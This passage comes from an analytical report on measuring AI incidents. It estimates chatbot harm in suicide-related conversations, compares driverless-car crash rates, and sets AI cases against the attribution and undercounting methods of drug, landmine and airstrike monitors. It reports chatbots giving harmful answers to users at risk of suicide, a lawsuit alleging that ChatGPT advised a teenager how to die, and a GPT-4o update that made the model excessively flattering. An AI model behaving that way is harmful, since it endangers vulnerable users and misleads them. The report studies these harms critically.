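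- **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18 per cent were American. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
- **Relevant conversations.** In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot, in every week of both years, gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
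- **Bad responses.** OpenAI had also published how often its successive models gave "undesired" answers in such conversations. From this the team assumed 60 per cent up to July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. That makes about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled. The rate of harm therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, which puts the case in the Mitigating class.

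The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60 per cent that the team assumed for every month of that year. The whole fall comes from the lower percentages for OpenAI's models from August 2025 onward. OpenAI measured those percentages on conversations it described as "challenging", so the models may have done better in ordinary ones. It published no such percentages for models before GPT-4o, so there is little evidence for the early 2024 figure.

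The weakest assumption is that every other chatbot behaved like ChatGPT. Google's Gemini, the second largest, had released no comparable data by May 2026. ChatGPT's share of use had fallen to around 60 per cent by late 2025, so the assumption covered more conversations in the year that matters most. Many of the best-known deaths involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion services such as Character.AI, where the chatbot plays a persona and tends to agree with the user. If only ChatGPT improved and every other chatbot stayed at 60 per cent, a rough recalculation gives about 5 million harmful conversations in 2025 and a rate of about 0.43. The rate still falls, but total harm doubles.

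The yearly totals also hide what happened within 2025. By the team's figures, chatbots had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week with American users in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The weekly figure rose to roughly 140,000 in July 2025, before the better models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a spike and its reversal look like a steady change.

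### How sure the classification is

To turn the estimates into probabilities, the team assumed that each harm figure was very likely accurate to within a factor of two and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw. The published weights are 58.6 per cent for Mitigating, 9.8 per cent for Escalating and 31.6 per cent for Unclassifiable.

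With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The method doesn't use these frequencies directly as weights. It treats only the difference between them, about 68 per cent, as classifiable and divides it between the two classes in proportion. The rule is cautious, because an even split between rising and falling would leave nothing classifiable. But the result depends heavily on the margins of error, which the team describes as rough. If the harm figures were accurate only to within a factor of three, Mitigating would drop to about 39 per cent and Unclassifiable would rise to about 49 per cent.

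The trackers contributed almost nothing to these estimates. A language model searched the AIID and a downloaded portion of AIM for matching incidents, and the researchers then read the matches.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful conversations per relevant one | 0.60 | 0.33 |
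| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Of the AIID's twelve matches for 2025, only six concerned individual people. Three others were safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Anyone relying on the raw matches would conclude that the problem had grown sixfold, judging by one tracker, or nearly tenfold, judging by the other.

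### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD corrects AIM's counts more simply, by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. The number of incidents has been rising, but their share of AI news has stayed roughly stable. The OECD's trend paper of February 2026 also tracks each theme's share of coverage over time, and finds that some are growing, some are shrinking and others come and go.

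Measuring AI incidents as a share of all AI news events corrects for changes in the amount of coverage. If newspapers double their coverage of AI and everything else stays the same, reported incidents and other AI stories both double and the share doesn't change. But the share is a poor measure of exposure, because the news isn't a sample of AI use. The denominator is the AI-tagged events that AIM gets from Event Registry, which include company results, product launches and political speeches. A hundred million people could start asking chatbots about their health without adding a single news event. A month with few product launches would raise the share of incidents even if no system had become more dangerous.

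Journalists also lose interest in familiar harms. They may cover the first lawsuit alleging that a chatbot contributed to a suicide at length and ignore the fiftieth, so the share could stay level while harm per use rises. A stable share could mean that AI is becoming safer, more dangerous or neither.

### Driverless cars

Exposure is much easier to measure for driverless cars than for chatbots, because a car's opportunity to crash grows with the miles it drives. Human drivers also provide a comparison group, which chatbots lack.

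Mengesha and colleagues applied their method here too. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, whose records contain 537 matching incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The method assigned a weight of 91 per cent to Mitigating.

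The mileage figure for 2025 is partly guesswork. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had announced its total, and the team divided that by the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. Using 68 per cent instead gives a 2025 rate of about 7.5, which is still a fall.

A change in the reporting rule is a bigger problem. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The new rule is closer to the standard for human drivers, so some of the fall between 2024 and 2025 may have occurred because companies no longer had to report scrapes. The method relies on incidents being recorded the same way over time, but the calculation doesn't adjust for this change.

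In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by reviewing crashes by hand. They work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They removed duplicate reports from NHTSA's records for 2021 to 2024, along with cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An inflated airbag qualified, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

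Waymo was the only company that had published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Smart Cities Dive reports that it had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, so the true gap may be wider.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports a rate 82 per cent lower for crashes with any reported injury and 95 per cent lower for crashes with a serious injury or death.

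| Source | What it counts | Driverless cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mengesha and colleagues, 2025 | Reported incidents, all companies | 5.4 | Not estimated |
| IIHS, 2021–24 | Crashes worth reporting to police, Waymo only | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

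The driverless rates differ mostly because the sources count different things, so comparing the 5.4 in the top row with the 4.06 below it would wrongly suggest that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74 per cent below the human rate instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it applies a national figure to a few cities.

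Other disputes concern how far the results extend. IIHS found Waymo's rate 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin result rests on about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance. The study left out freeways, where Waymo did not then operate. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object similarly to Waymo's own data, because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurers' trade body NAMIC wants claims data, including the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs, before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones.

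Even the independent study took its driverless mileage from Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their miles, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. According to Mondaq, NHTSA has said it will consider requiring companies to report mileage and fleet size in a proposed rule. Teoh and his co-authors say their method of reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow.

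California collects mileage and compulsory collision reports from companies that test driverless cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's record of driverless-car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the news-based count was almost no guide to which months had more collisions. The AIID's count stayed flat while mileage grew, which suggested a falling rate of incidents per mile, but with so few incidents the fall could easily have been due to chance.

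### When the rate falls and the total rises

A lower rate of harm doesn't help the additional people who are harmed as more people use a product. By the framework's estimate, chatbots had 1.6 million more harmful conversations with Americans in 2025 than in 2024, but its label for that result is "Mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues accept this point and ask readers to look at the underlying totals as well as the label. But a busy official may see only the label and assume the problem needs no more attention.

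Which figure matters depends on the decision. A crisis line planning next year's staffing needs the total, while an engineer checking whether a new safeguard worked needs the rate. The two are easier to reconcile for driverless cars, because many robotaxi trips replace trips with a human driver. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. Nobody can make the same comparison for chatbots, because some of the 12 million conversations may have replaced a call to a crisis line and others may have replaced telling no one. A rate of 0.33 can therefore only be used to compare chatbots with their own past.

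### Harm that people intend

Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because the people responsible don't publish how often they try. One example is the framework's question about investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices). Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but there is no comparable figure for earlier years.

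Suppose the analyst takes the whole increase as a guide to AI scams anyway. The rate then rose by half relative to the number of American adults online, which is about 249 million and hardly changing, but it probably fell relative to the number of scam attempts. Security firms have reported increases as large as 1,300 per cent in a year for deepfake fraud attempts on call centres, and if scam attempts in general had grown that fast, the success rate would have dropped by about nine-tenths. Attempts are the denominator that matters, but nobody has counted them. The team abstained, though they thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses.

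They also declined to give a result for AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms, where the best available dataset showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Abraham and colleagues did produce a result for deepfakes, but they estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular open-source tools, giving older bookmarks less weight. That number measures programmers' interest in the tools and is weak evidence of how many deepfakes people made or how many people saw them.

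Abstaining from a classification is more useful when someone already holds the missing number. The framework could not classify wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, partly because no one compiles the number of searches that state and local police run. The AIID's matches suggest that such arrests increased between 2022 and 2024, but the share of cities using the technology was probably growing too. Unlike scam attempts, police searches happen inside public agencies, and the logs of Flock's licence plate readers show that a system can record every search. A legislature could require police to publish the number of facial recognition searches each year without waiting for agreement on what counts as an AI incident.

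## How monitors decide what caused a harm and who is responsible

If police had to publish how many facial recognition searches they run, analysts would have a denominator for wrongful arrests. To get the numerator, somebody would still have to judge whether the software's match led to each arrest or whether the police would have arrested the same person anyway. The older monitors have written rules for such judgements. They require different evidence because it is usually unclear who carried out an airstrike, whereas with a drug reaction it is usually the cause that is unclear.

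### Airwars' two grades

Airwars gives each incident two grades. One, called harm status, rates the claim that a particular party hurt civilians.

| Harm status | What Airwars requires |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | A named party has accepted responsibility for the deaths or injuries |
| Fair | At least two credible sources, and likely or confirmed military action by that party nearby on that date |
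| Weak | A single source, though often with victims' details and pictures |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible, or about whether anyone came to harm |
| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were fighters, that another party was probably responsible, or that no civilians were hurt |
| No civilian harm reported | A strike of public interest, such as a US counter-terrorism strike, without any claim of civilian harm |

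The other grade, strike status, covers only who carried out the strike. It is "declared" if a party has said it carried out the strike, "likely" if at least two sources name the same party, "contested" if the sources disagree, and "single source claim" if only one source names a party.

Under these rules, grades depend mostly on the number of sources and on admissions, so a reader can check a grade against the archived material. However, the top grade, "confirmed", requires the accused party to accept responsibility. Until it does, even an incident with photographs, names and twenty witnesses stays at "fair", and an army that never responds will never have a confirmed case. "Fair" therefore covers evidence ranging from adequate to overwhelming.

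Airwars had to loosen the rule for Gaza, where bombardment has been so intense that neighbours rarely name the attacker. Under the usual rule, many well-documented incidents would have dropped to "weak" or "contested" because no second source named the attacker. In its note on Gaza, Airwars therefore accepts an incident as "fair" if the harm is credible and at least one source mentions a belligerent. The strike status still reads "single source claim", so readers can see how little explicit attribution there is. If no source names a belligerent, the incident counts as contested.

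The looser rule can blame the wrong side, because what everybody assumes is sometimes false. Rockets fired by Palestinian groups can fall short inside Gaza, and if the only source to name an attacker blames Israel, the rule would not catch the mistake. I would still defend the change, because Airwars published it and kept the strike status as a separate grade. But the share of "fair" incidents in Gaza is not comparable with the share in Syria.

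### The mine and the people who laid it

A mine can lie in the ground for decades before someone steps on it. Landmine Monitor therefore treats what device caused a casualty and who laid it as separate questions, and it counts the casualty even if nobody knows who laid the device.

Once a researcher concludes that the victim set off the device, the Monitor classifies the device by type, such as a factory-made antipersonnel mine, an improvised mine, an antivehicle mine or an unexploded shell. A clearance team can identify a mine from its casing or fragments, but a local newspaper may write only "landmine". For 2024, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributed 2,077 casualties to improvised mines and 1,540 to manufactured antipersonnel mines, together about 58% of the 6,279 it recorded.

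Occasionally the type of mine also shows who laid it. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian bomb-disposal technicians had found POM-3 mines in the Kharkiv region, a new type that Russia makes and Ukraine was not known to hold. More often the type isn't enough to identify who laid the mine. After mines injured Thai soldiers on the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thai officials identified them as PMN-2s, a Soviet design, and said that Cambodia had laid them recently. Cambodia answered that old mines from its past wars remained in the area. Both governments could agree on the type and still dispute how long the mines had been in the ground, which matters for deciding who was responsible. To settle that, an investigator needs evidence such as the condition of the casing, the stocks each government has declared under the treaty, or a record of who held the ground.

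The Monitor does not grade allegations of use, so readers have to infer its confidence from the wording. Its 2025 edition states as a fact that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. It describes "increasing indications" of use by Ukraine and adds that the scale is unclear. On the border dispute, it reports Thailand's accusation and Cambodia's denial without taking a side. A careful reader can follow these distinctions, but the wording is sometimes inconsistent. The edition's list of findings states that Iran and North Korea used mines along their borders, then attributes the same claim to "reports" just below.

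### Scales for suspected drug reactions

The scales for drugs deal only with cause. The one that the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre recommend has six categories.

| Category | What the assessor must find |
| --- | --- |
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug can explain the reaction; it is a specific, recognised disorder; it responded plausibly when the patient stopped the drug and, if necessary, returned on a second try |
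| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another disease or drug could also explain it |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | More data needed, or on the way |
| Unassessable | Too little information, or contradictory information, with no way to add to it |

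Words such as "plausible" leave a lot to the assessor. In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues published a questionnaire that replaces them with points.

| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Have earlier reports conclusively linked the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the reaction appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped, or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
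| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did it change in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
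| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

An answer of "don't know" scores 0. A total of 9 or more makes the link definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

Naranjo's team had doctors and pharmacists judge 63 published cases with and without the questionnaire. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 without the questionnaire and from 0.69 to 0.86 with it. Cases published in medical journals are better documented than most reports, so everyday agreement is probably lower. Even senior specialists can agree poorly without a scoring system. When Arimone and colleagues (2005) had five of them judge 150 drug-event pairs this way, kappa was only about 0.2. Agreement was also poor between two methods, the WHO-Uppsala categories and the Naranjo score, when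 Belhekar and colleagues (2014) applied both to the same set of Indian reports. Agbabiaka, Savović and Ernst reviewed 34 methods in 2008 and concluded that none was universally accepted.

Assessors can also agree and still be wrong. Before the trial that exposed Vioxx's danger, a heart attack in an elderly user would have scored 2, or "possible". It would have received +2 for following the drug, +1 because blood tests confirmed the heart attack, and −1 because age or smoking alone could have caused it. Even if every assessor had agreed on that score for every such patient, the scores would not have revealed that the drug was dangerous.

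### How the AIID assigns roles

The but-for test that Atherton and McGregor set for the AIID's editors is looser than either drug scale. It is roughly equivalent to Naranjo's fifth question, and editors need only conclude that it is "probably" met. An AI system that meets the test is "implicated", which, according to the guide, does not mean that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical fault.

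Separate fields record the alleged developer, who built or supplied the system; the alleged deployer, who chose or used it in the setting where the harm occurred; the people or institutions allegedly harmed; and the systems involved. The same company can be both developer and deployer. These fields describe the chain of responsibility in more detail than Airwars or Landmine Monitor does, but they do not show how much each party contributed or how good the evidence against each one is.

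### Two AI cases under every scheme

More than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years have involved facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In one of these cases, police in Florida arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska man, on suspicion of check fraud in Kentucky, and he spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska. He is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who he says relied on the facial recognition match alone. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

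The second case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT advised him on how to do it, as Arshad reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025). OpenAI replied in court that a full reading of the chat history showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also claimed that the chatbot had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it others were ignoring his cries for help.

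The drug scales were not designed for arrests or conversations. In the table below, the match or the chatbot takes the place of the drug, and the arrest or the death takes the place of the reaction.

| Scheme | Osorio's arrest | Raine's death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars, harm status | Fair: the dropped charges support his account | Contested: the two sides give opposing causes |
| Airwars, strike status | Single source claim that the match was the only basis | Declared: OpenAI accepts that its chatbot held the conversations |
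| Landmine Monitor, device | Facial recognition, maker not named | ChatGPT |
| Landmine Monitor, user | Osorio accuses the detective, who denies wrongdoing | The family accuses OpenAI, which denies causing the death |
| WHO-Uppsala | Probable if the police had nothing else, otherwise possible | Possible |
| Naranjo | 5 (probable) if the police had nothing else, otherwise 2 (possible) | 2 (possible) |
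| AIID | Match implicated; police department and detective as deployers | Chatbot allegedly implicated; OpenAI as developer and deployer |

The missing evidence about the arrest is in police files: the image the detective searched with, the other candidates the software returned, and whatever else he knew when he applied for the warrant. The judge saw "good reason" to think that a full account of how the detective identified Osorio would have stopped the warrant. This is also a but-for test, applied to what the detective left out instead of to the software. Both can be but-for causes, because the arrest required a false match and an incomplete warrant application. The ruling allows the claim to proceed but does not establish what the detective did.

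A Detroit case shows how much depends on what people do after a facial recognition match. Police ran petrol station video through the software and then put a file photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up, where the victim of a carjacking picked her out. In August 2025 a judge dismissed her suit against the officer who sought the warrant, saying her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Without the match her photograph would probably never have been in the line-up, so the software counts as implicated under the AIID's test, as it does in Osorio's case. The two lawsuits fared differently because a witness identified Woodruff between the match and the arrest, and a tracker that records only "AI implicated" would omit that difference.

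Raine's Naranjo score depends on question 5, which asks whether something other than the chatbot could have caused his death. He died after using the chatbot (+2) and nobody doubts that it was a suicide (+1), which gives 3 points. If his earlier suicidal thoughts could have led to his death without the chatbot, the score drops to 2. If the assessor doesn't know, it stays at 3. It reaches 5, or "probable", only if the assessor rules out every other cause. The questions about stopping and restarting the drug, which are the most useful for separating drug reactions from coincidence, can't be answered after a death.

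The chat log may supply evidence that the drug scales cannot. The two sides in the Raine case are relying on different parts of it, and the same is happening in other suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes how Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died, counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of the boy's ChatGPT sessions. Anyone with the log can check that number. Determining whether those conversations changed what the boy did is much harder and requires the rest of the log, his medical history and testimony from people who knew him. More logs will reach the courts, since Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted new complaints from eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs in a single week of October.

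### Why AI cases are harder to attribute

Several organisations may contribute to one harm. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 after facial recognition falsely matched him to a man suspected of trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Wrongfully arrested individuals* page lists the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office as both developer and deployer of the system, and the Jacksonville sheriff and the Jacksonville Beach police as deployers. It does not name the software's maker, listing only "facial recognition system developers". In Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names the city of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the Jacksonville sheriff as defendants, but not Pinellas County. Neither list is wrong, because the AIID records who took part and Dillon's lawyers were choosing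 whom they could sue.

Models also change while their names stay the same. In April 2025, the month Raine died, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several apparently beneficial changes may have caused the problem in combination. An outsider with only screenshots has little chance of identifying the cause if the developer, with all its internal records, can only guess.

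The accused party often holds the evidence, such as a chatbot company's logs or a police force's search records, whereas with a drug, the patient's doctor keeps the medical record. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in AIAAIC, found that developers and the organisations using AI disclosed so little that causes inside them were underrepresented. Courts can force some disclosure. In *State v. Miles*, a New Jersey murder case, the justices held that defendants will in most cases need basic information about a facial recognition search to get a fair trial, according to EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case. That ruling helps people charged with crimes, but not a job applicant who suspects an algorithm rejected them.

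### How far classifiers of AI incidents agree

Several studies have measured agreement on AI incidents, mostly on easier questions than cause. Allmendinger and colleagues had two coders identify the companies behind each incident. Their kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for who provided the system and 0.66 to 0.84 for who deployed it. This fits the cases above, where the list of deployers is longer and vaguer. In tests for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, people judged whether incidents matched a precise monitoring question. Their average kappa was 0.56 for injuries from driverless cars and 0.68 for chatbots. A language model agreed with these raters slightly better than they agreed with one another, at 0.69 and 0.81. However, there were only a few pairs of raters, and one perfect score may have come from a rater seeing the model's labels.

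For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers tagged five incidents. Their labels overlapped by 71 per cent on average, and they disagreed most about harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified what organisations did after an incident. Its two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 overall but only 0.17 on one subcategory, protections against conflicts of interest, so a good overall score can hide a label that is applied too inconsistently to be of much use.

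The strongest agreement on cause comes from work inside a company's systems. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four root causes, and when they relabelled a sample of 31, agreement (kappa) was 0.89. These were technical failures rather than harms to the public, and there were only four categories, but the result suggests that people can agree on causes when they have the records and a tested rulebook. Teams working from news stories are more cautious. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigns one main failure to each of 1,331 incidents involving children but makes no causal claims, because the accounts vary so much in detail.

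None of these figures measures whether two AIID editors would agree on the but-for question. Every record depends on that judgement, and testing their agreement would take only two editors and a few dozen cases.

Automated labels can conflict with the records they describe. Police jailed Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, over a fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1416* (2026) describes police who "allegedly relied on a purported facial recognition match", but a machine classification on the same page gives the main cause as "AI". Lipps blames people, and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). AIM's software is no more reliable. Its explanation in the OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026),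 about a similar arrest in Oklahoma, is that the match "directly caused" the arrest, although the summary says the authorities had failed to verify the match. The summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) lists three wrongful arrests, yet the machine-written reason beneath it states that there was no direct or indirect harm.

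### Whether AI trackers should publish grades

The AIID's totals count an admitted incident the same as one that rests on a single lawsuit. The editors' wording distinguishes them, but users can't easily sort incidents by "allegedly" in a title, and the word may refer to the harm, the use of AI or the blame. Airwars' grades let users choose a threshold and see how much a total depends on it. Airwars also keeps discounted cases public, so outsiders can see what its researchers got wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records of failures and attacks involving AI agents, partly follows this approach. It notes separately whether a real party suffered a real consequence and flags cases where the agent's causal role is debatable.

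The AIID has reasons not to grade the evidence for its incidents. Grading would require its editors to judge allegations, which they avoid. A company could threaten to sue over a high grade, and its lawyers could cite a "weak" grade against a bereaved family. If the AIID copied Airwars' top grade, "confirmed", companies could avoid it by staying silent. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found formal responses to only 48 of the AIID's 962 incidents, so hardly any record could be "confirmed". Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no responses. Grading by the number of sources would also fail, because coverage of a lawsuit usually rests on one complaint. Editors would have to revisit each grade as lawsuits progressed.

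These objections are good reasons not to grade the cause, but they are much weaker against publishing the kind of evidence behind each part of a record. An editor could mark the harm, the involvement of AI and the responsible party separately as alleged by one side, as independently documented, or as admitted or established by a court. In Osorio's case, the harm is documented, but it is only alleged that the detective had nothing but the match. In Raine's, the death is documented and OpenAI admits the conversations took place, but it disputes the alleged link between them. Editors already have to work this out to choose between "allegedly" and a plain statement, so marking new records would take only modest extra work. Marking the more than a thousand older records would be a real burden, so I would leave them unmarked until somebody needs them.

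## How many cases go unrecorded, and which ones

Labelling the evidence behind each record would help readers use the cases a tracker has, but it would not show how much harm went unrecorded. Researchers have measured what the older monitors miss for decades. They usually find every case in a small area by other means, such as reading hospital notes or surveying households, and then check how many of those cases the monitor recorded. The share missed varies enormously, even within one system, and some kinds of cases are more likely to be missed than others.

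### Drug reactions

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had not reached the reporting scheme. In the middle half of the studies, the missing share ran from 82 to 98 per cent. To estimate the true number of reactions, a regulator would have to multiply its reports by about 6 at the low end of that range and by 50 at the high end.

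Reporting schemes are mainly meant to collect reports of serious drug reactions. General practitioners failed to report a median of 80 per cent of these, compared with 95 per cent of all reactions. Hospital doctors failed to report 95 per cent even of serious reactions.

Later studies have avoided a single figure, because the share of cases reported depends so much on the drug and the reaction. Alatawi and Hansen (2017) compared reports in the FDA's database with the number of cases they would expect from drug use and known risks. For statins, the share reported ranged from a small fraction of 1 per cent for some reactions to almost half for others. Miller and colleagues (2020) did the same for the American vaccine reporting system, which had received between 13 and 76 per cent of the expected cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. Rosenthal and Chen (1995)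 had found an even wider spread. Doctors reported about seven in ten cases of polio caused by the oral vaccine, but fewer than one in a hundred rashes after the measles vaccine.

Polio in a newly vaccinated child is alarming and hard to explain except by the vaccine, whereas a rash is usually mild and has many possible causes. García-Abeijon and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals do not report adverse drug reactions. In more than four-fifths of the studies, the reasons included a belief that only serious reactions need to be reported and a lack of time or interest. In about a third, professionals said it was nearly impossible to know whether the drug was responsible. Heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx posed this problem.

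### What arrived late in the landmine count

Landmine Monitor's undercount of 2025 casualties shrank over five months. Its preliminary total in June 2026 was a little over 5,000 casualties in 40 countries. The total in the November edition was at least 6,929.

Myanmar accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase. In June the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor had only one source for the country, the UN children's agency UNICEF. By November researchers had finished combining their sources, and Myanmar's figure had risen by 1,146. Syria's figure, which ABC News reported as 1,602 in November, was the same as in June.

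The late data also lowered the civilian share of casualties whose status was recorded, from 95 per cent in June to 84 per cent in November. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that several hundred of the late additions were fighters, who seldom appear in the records of a children's agency. Most of the late additions were survivors. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives the final count as at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, so 28 per cent of the casualties died, compared with 30 per cent in the June data.

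Mine casualties rose by 10 per cent from the previous year's total of 6,279, but the June figure suggested a fall of up to a fifth. The Monitor warned in June that its figures were minimums and that research was still in progress, but readers could not have known from this that the trend would reverse.

Late data cannot fill every gap. In Nigeria the preliminary count relied on the ACLED news compilation, which records deaths for each event but has no field for injuries. Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Strengthening Data Collection on Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons* lists this focus on deaths among the main causes of undercounting, along with poor access when fighting is heaviest, shifting media attention and a shortage of researchers who read the local language. Hospital records have the opposite gap, since they omit people who died before reaching a hospital.

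### Airstrikes on Islamic State

Airwars estimates that the US-led coalition killed between 8,194 and 13,249 civilians in Iraq and Syria. The coalition's own figure is a little over 1,400, between a tenth and a sixth of that estimate. According to Karlshoej-Pedersen (2022), the United Kingdom had evidence of just one civilian casualty from seven years of its operations. Mark Lancaster, a former armed forces minister, said in 2019 that the government did not believe this was the true number.

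Officials missed a larger share of deaths in some places than in others, so an analyst cannot correct their figures by multiplying them all by the same number. Airwars' staff calculated in 2022 that the United States had accepted more than a third of the deaths alleged in the battle of Mosul, but only 3 per cent of even the lowest estimate for the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria. A reader of the official figures would misjudge both the total and where most of the harm occurred. In Somalia, the United States had acknowledged five civilian deaths from at least 254 raids and strikes since 2007, while Airwars' minimum was 78.

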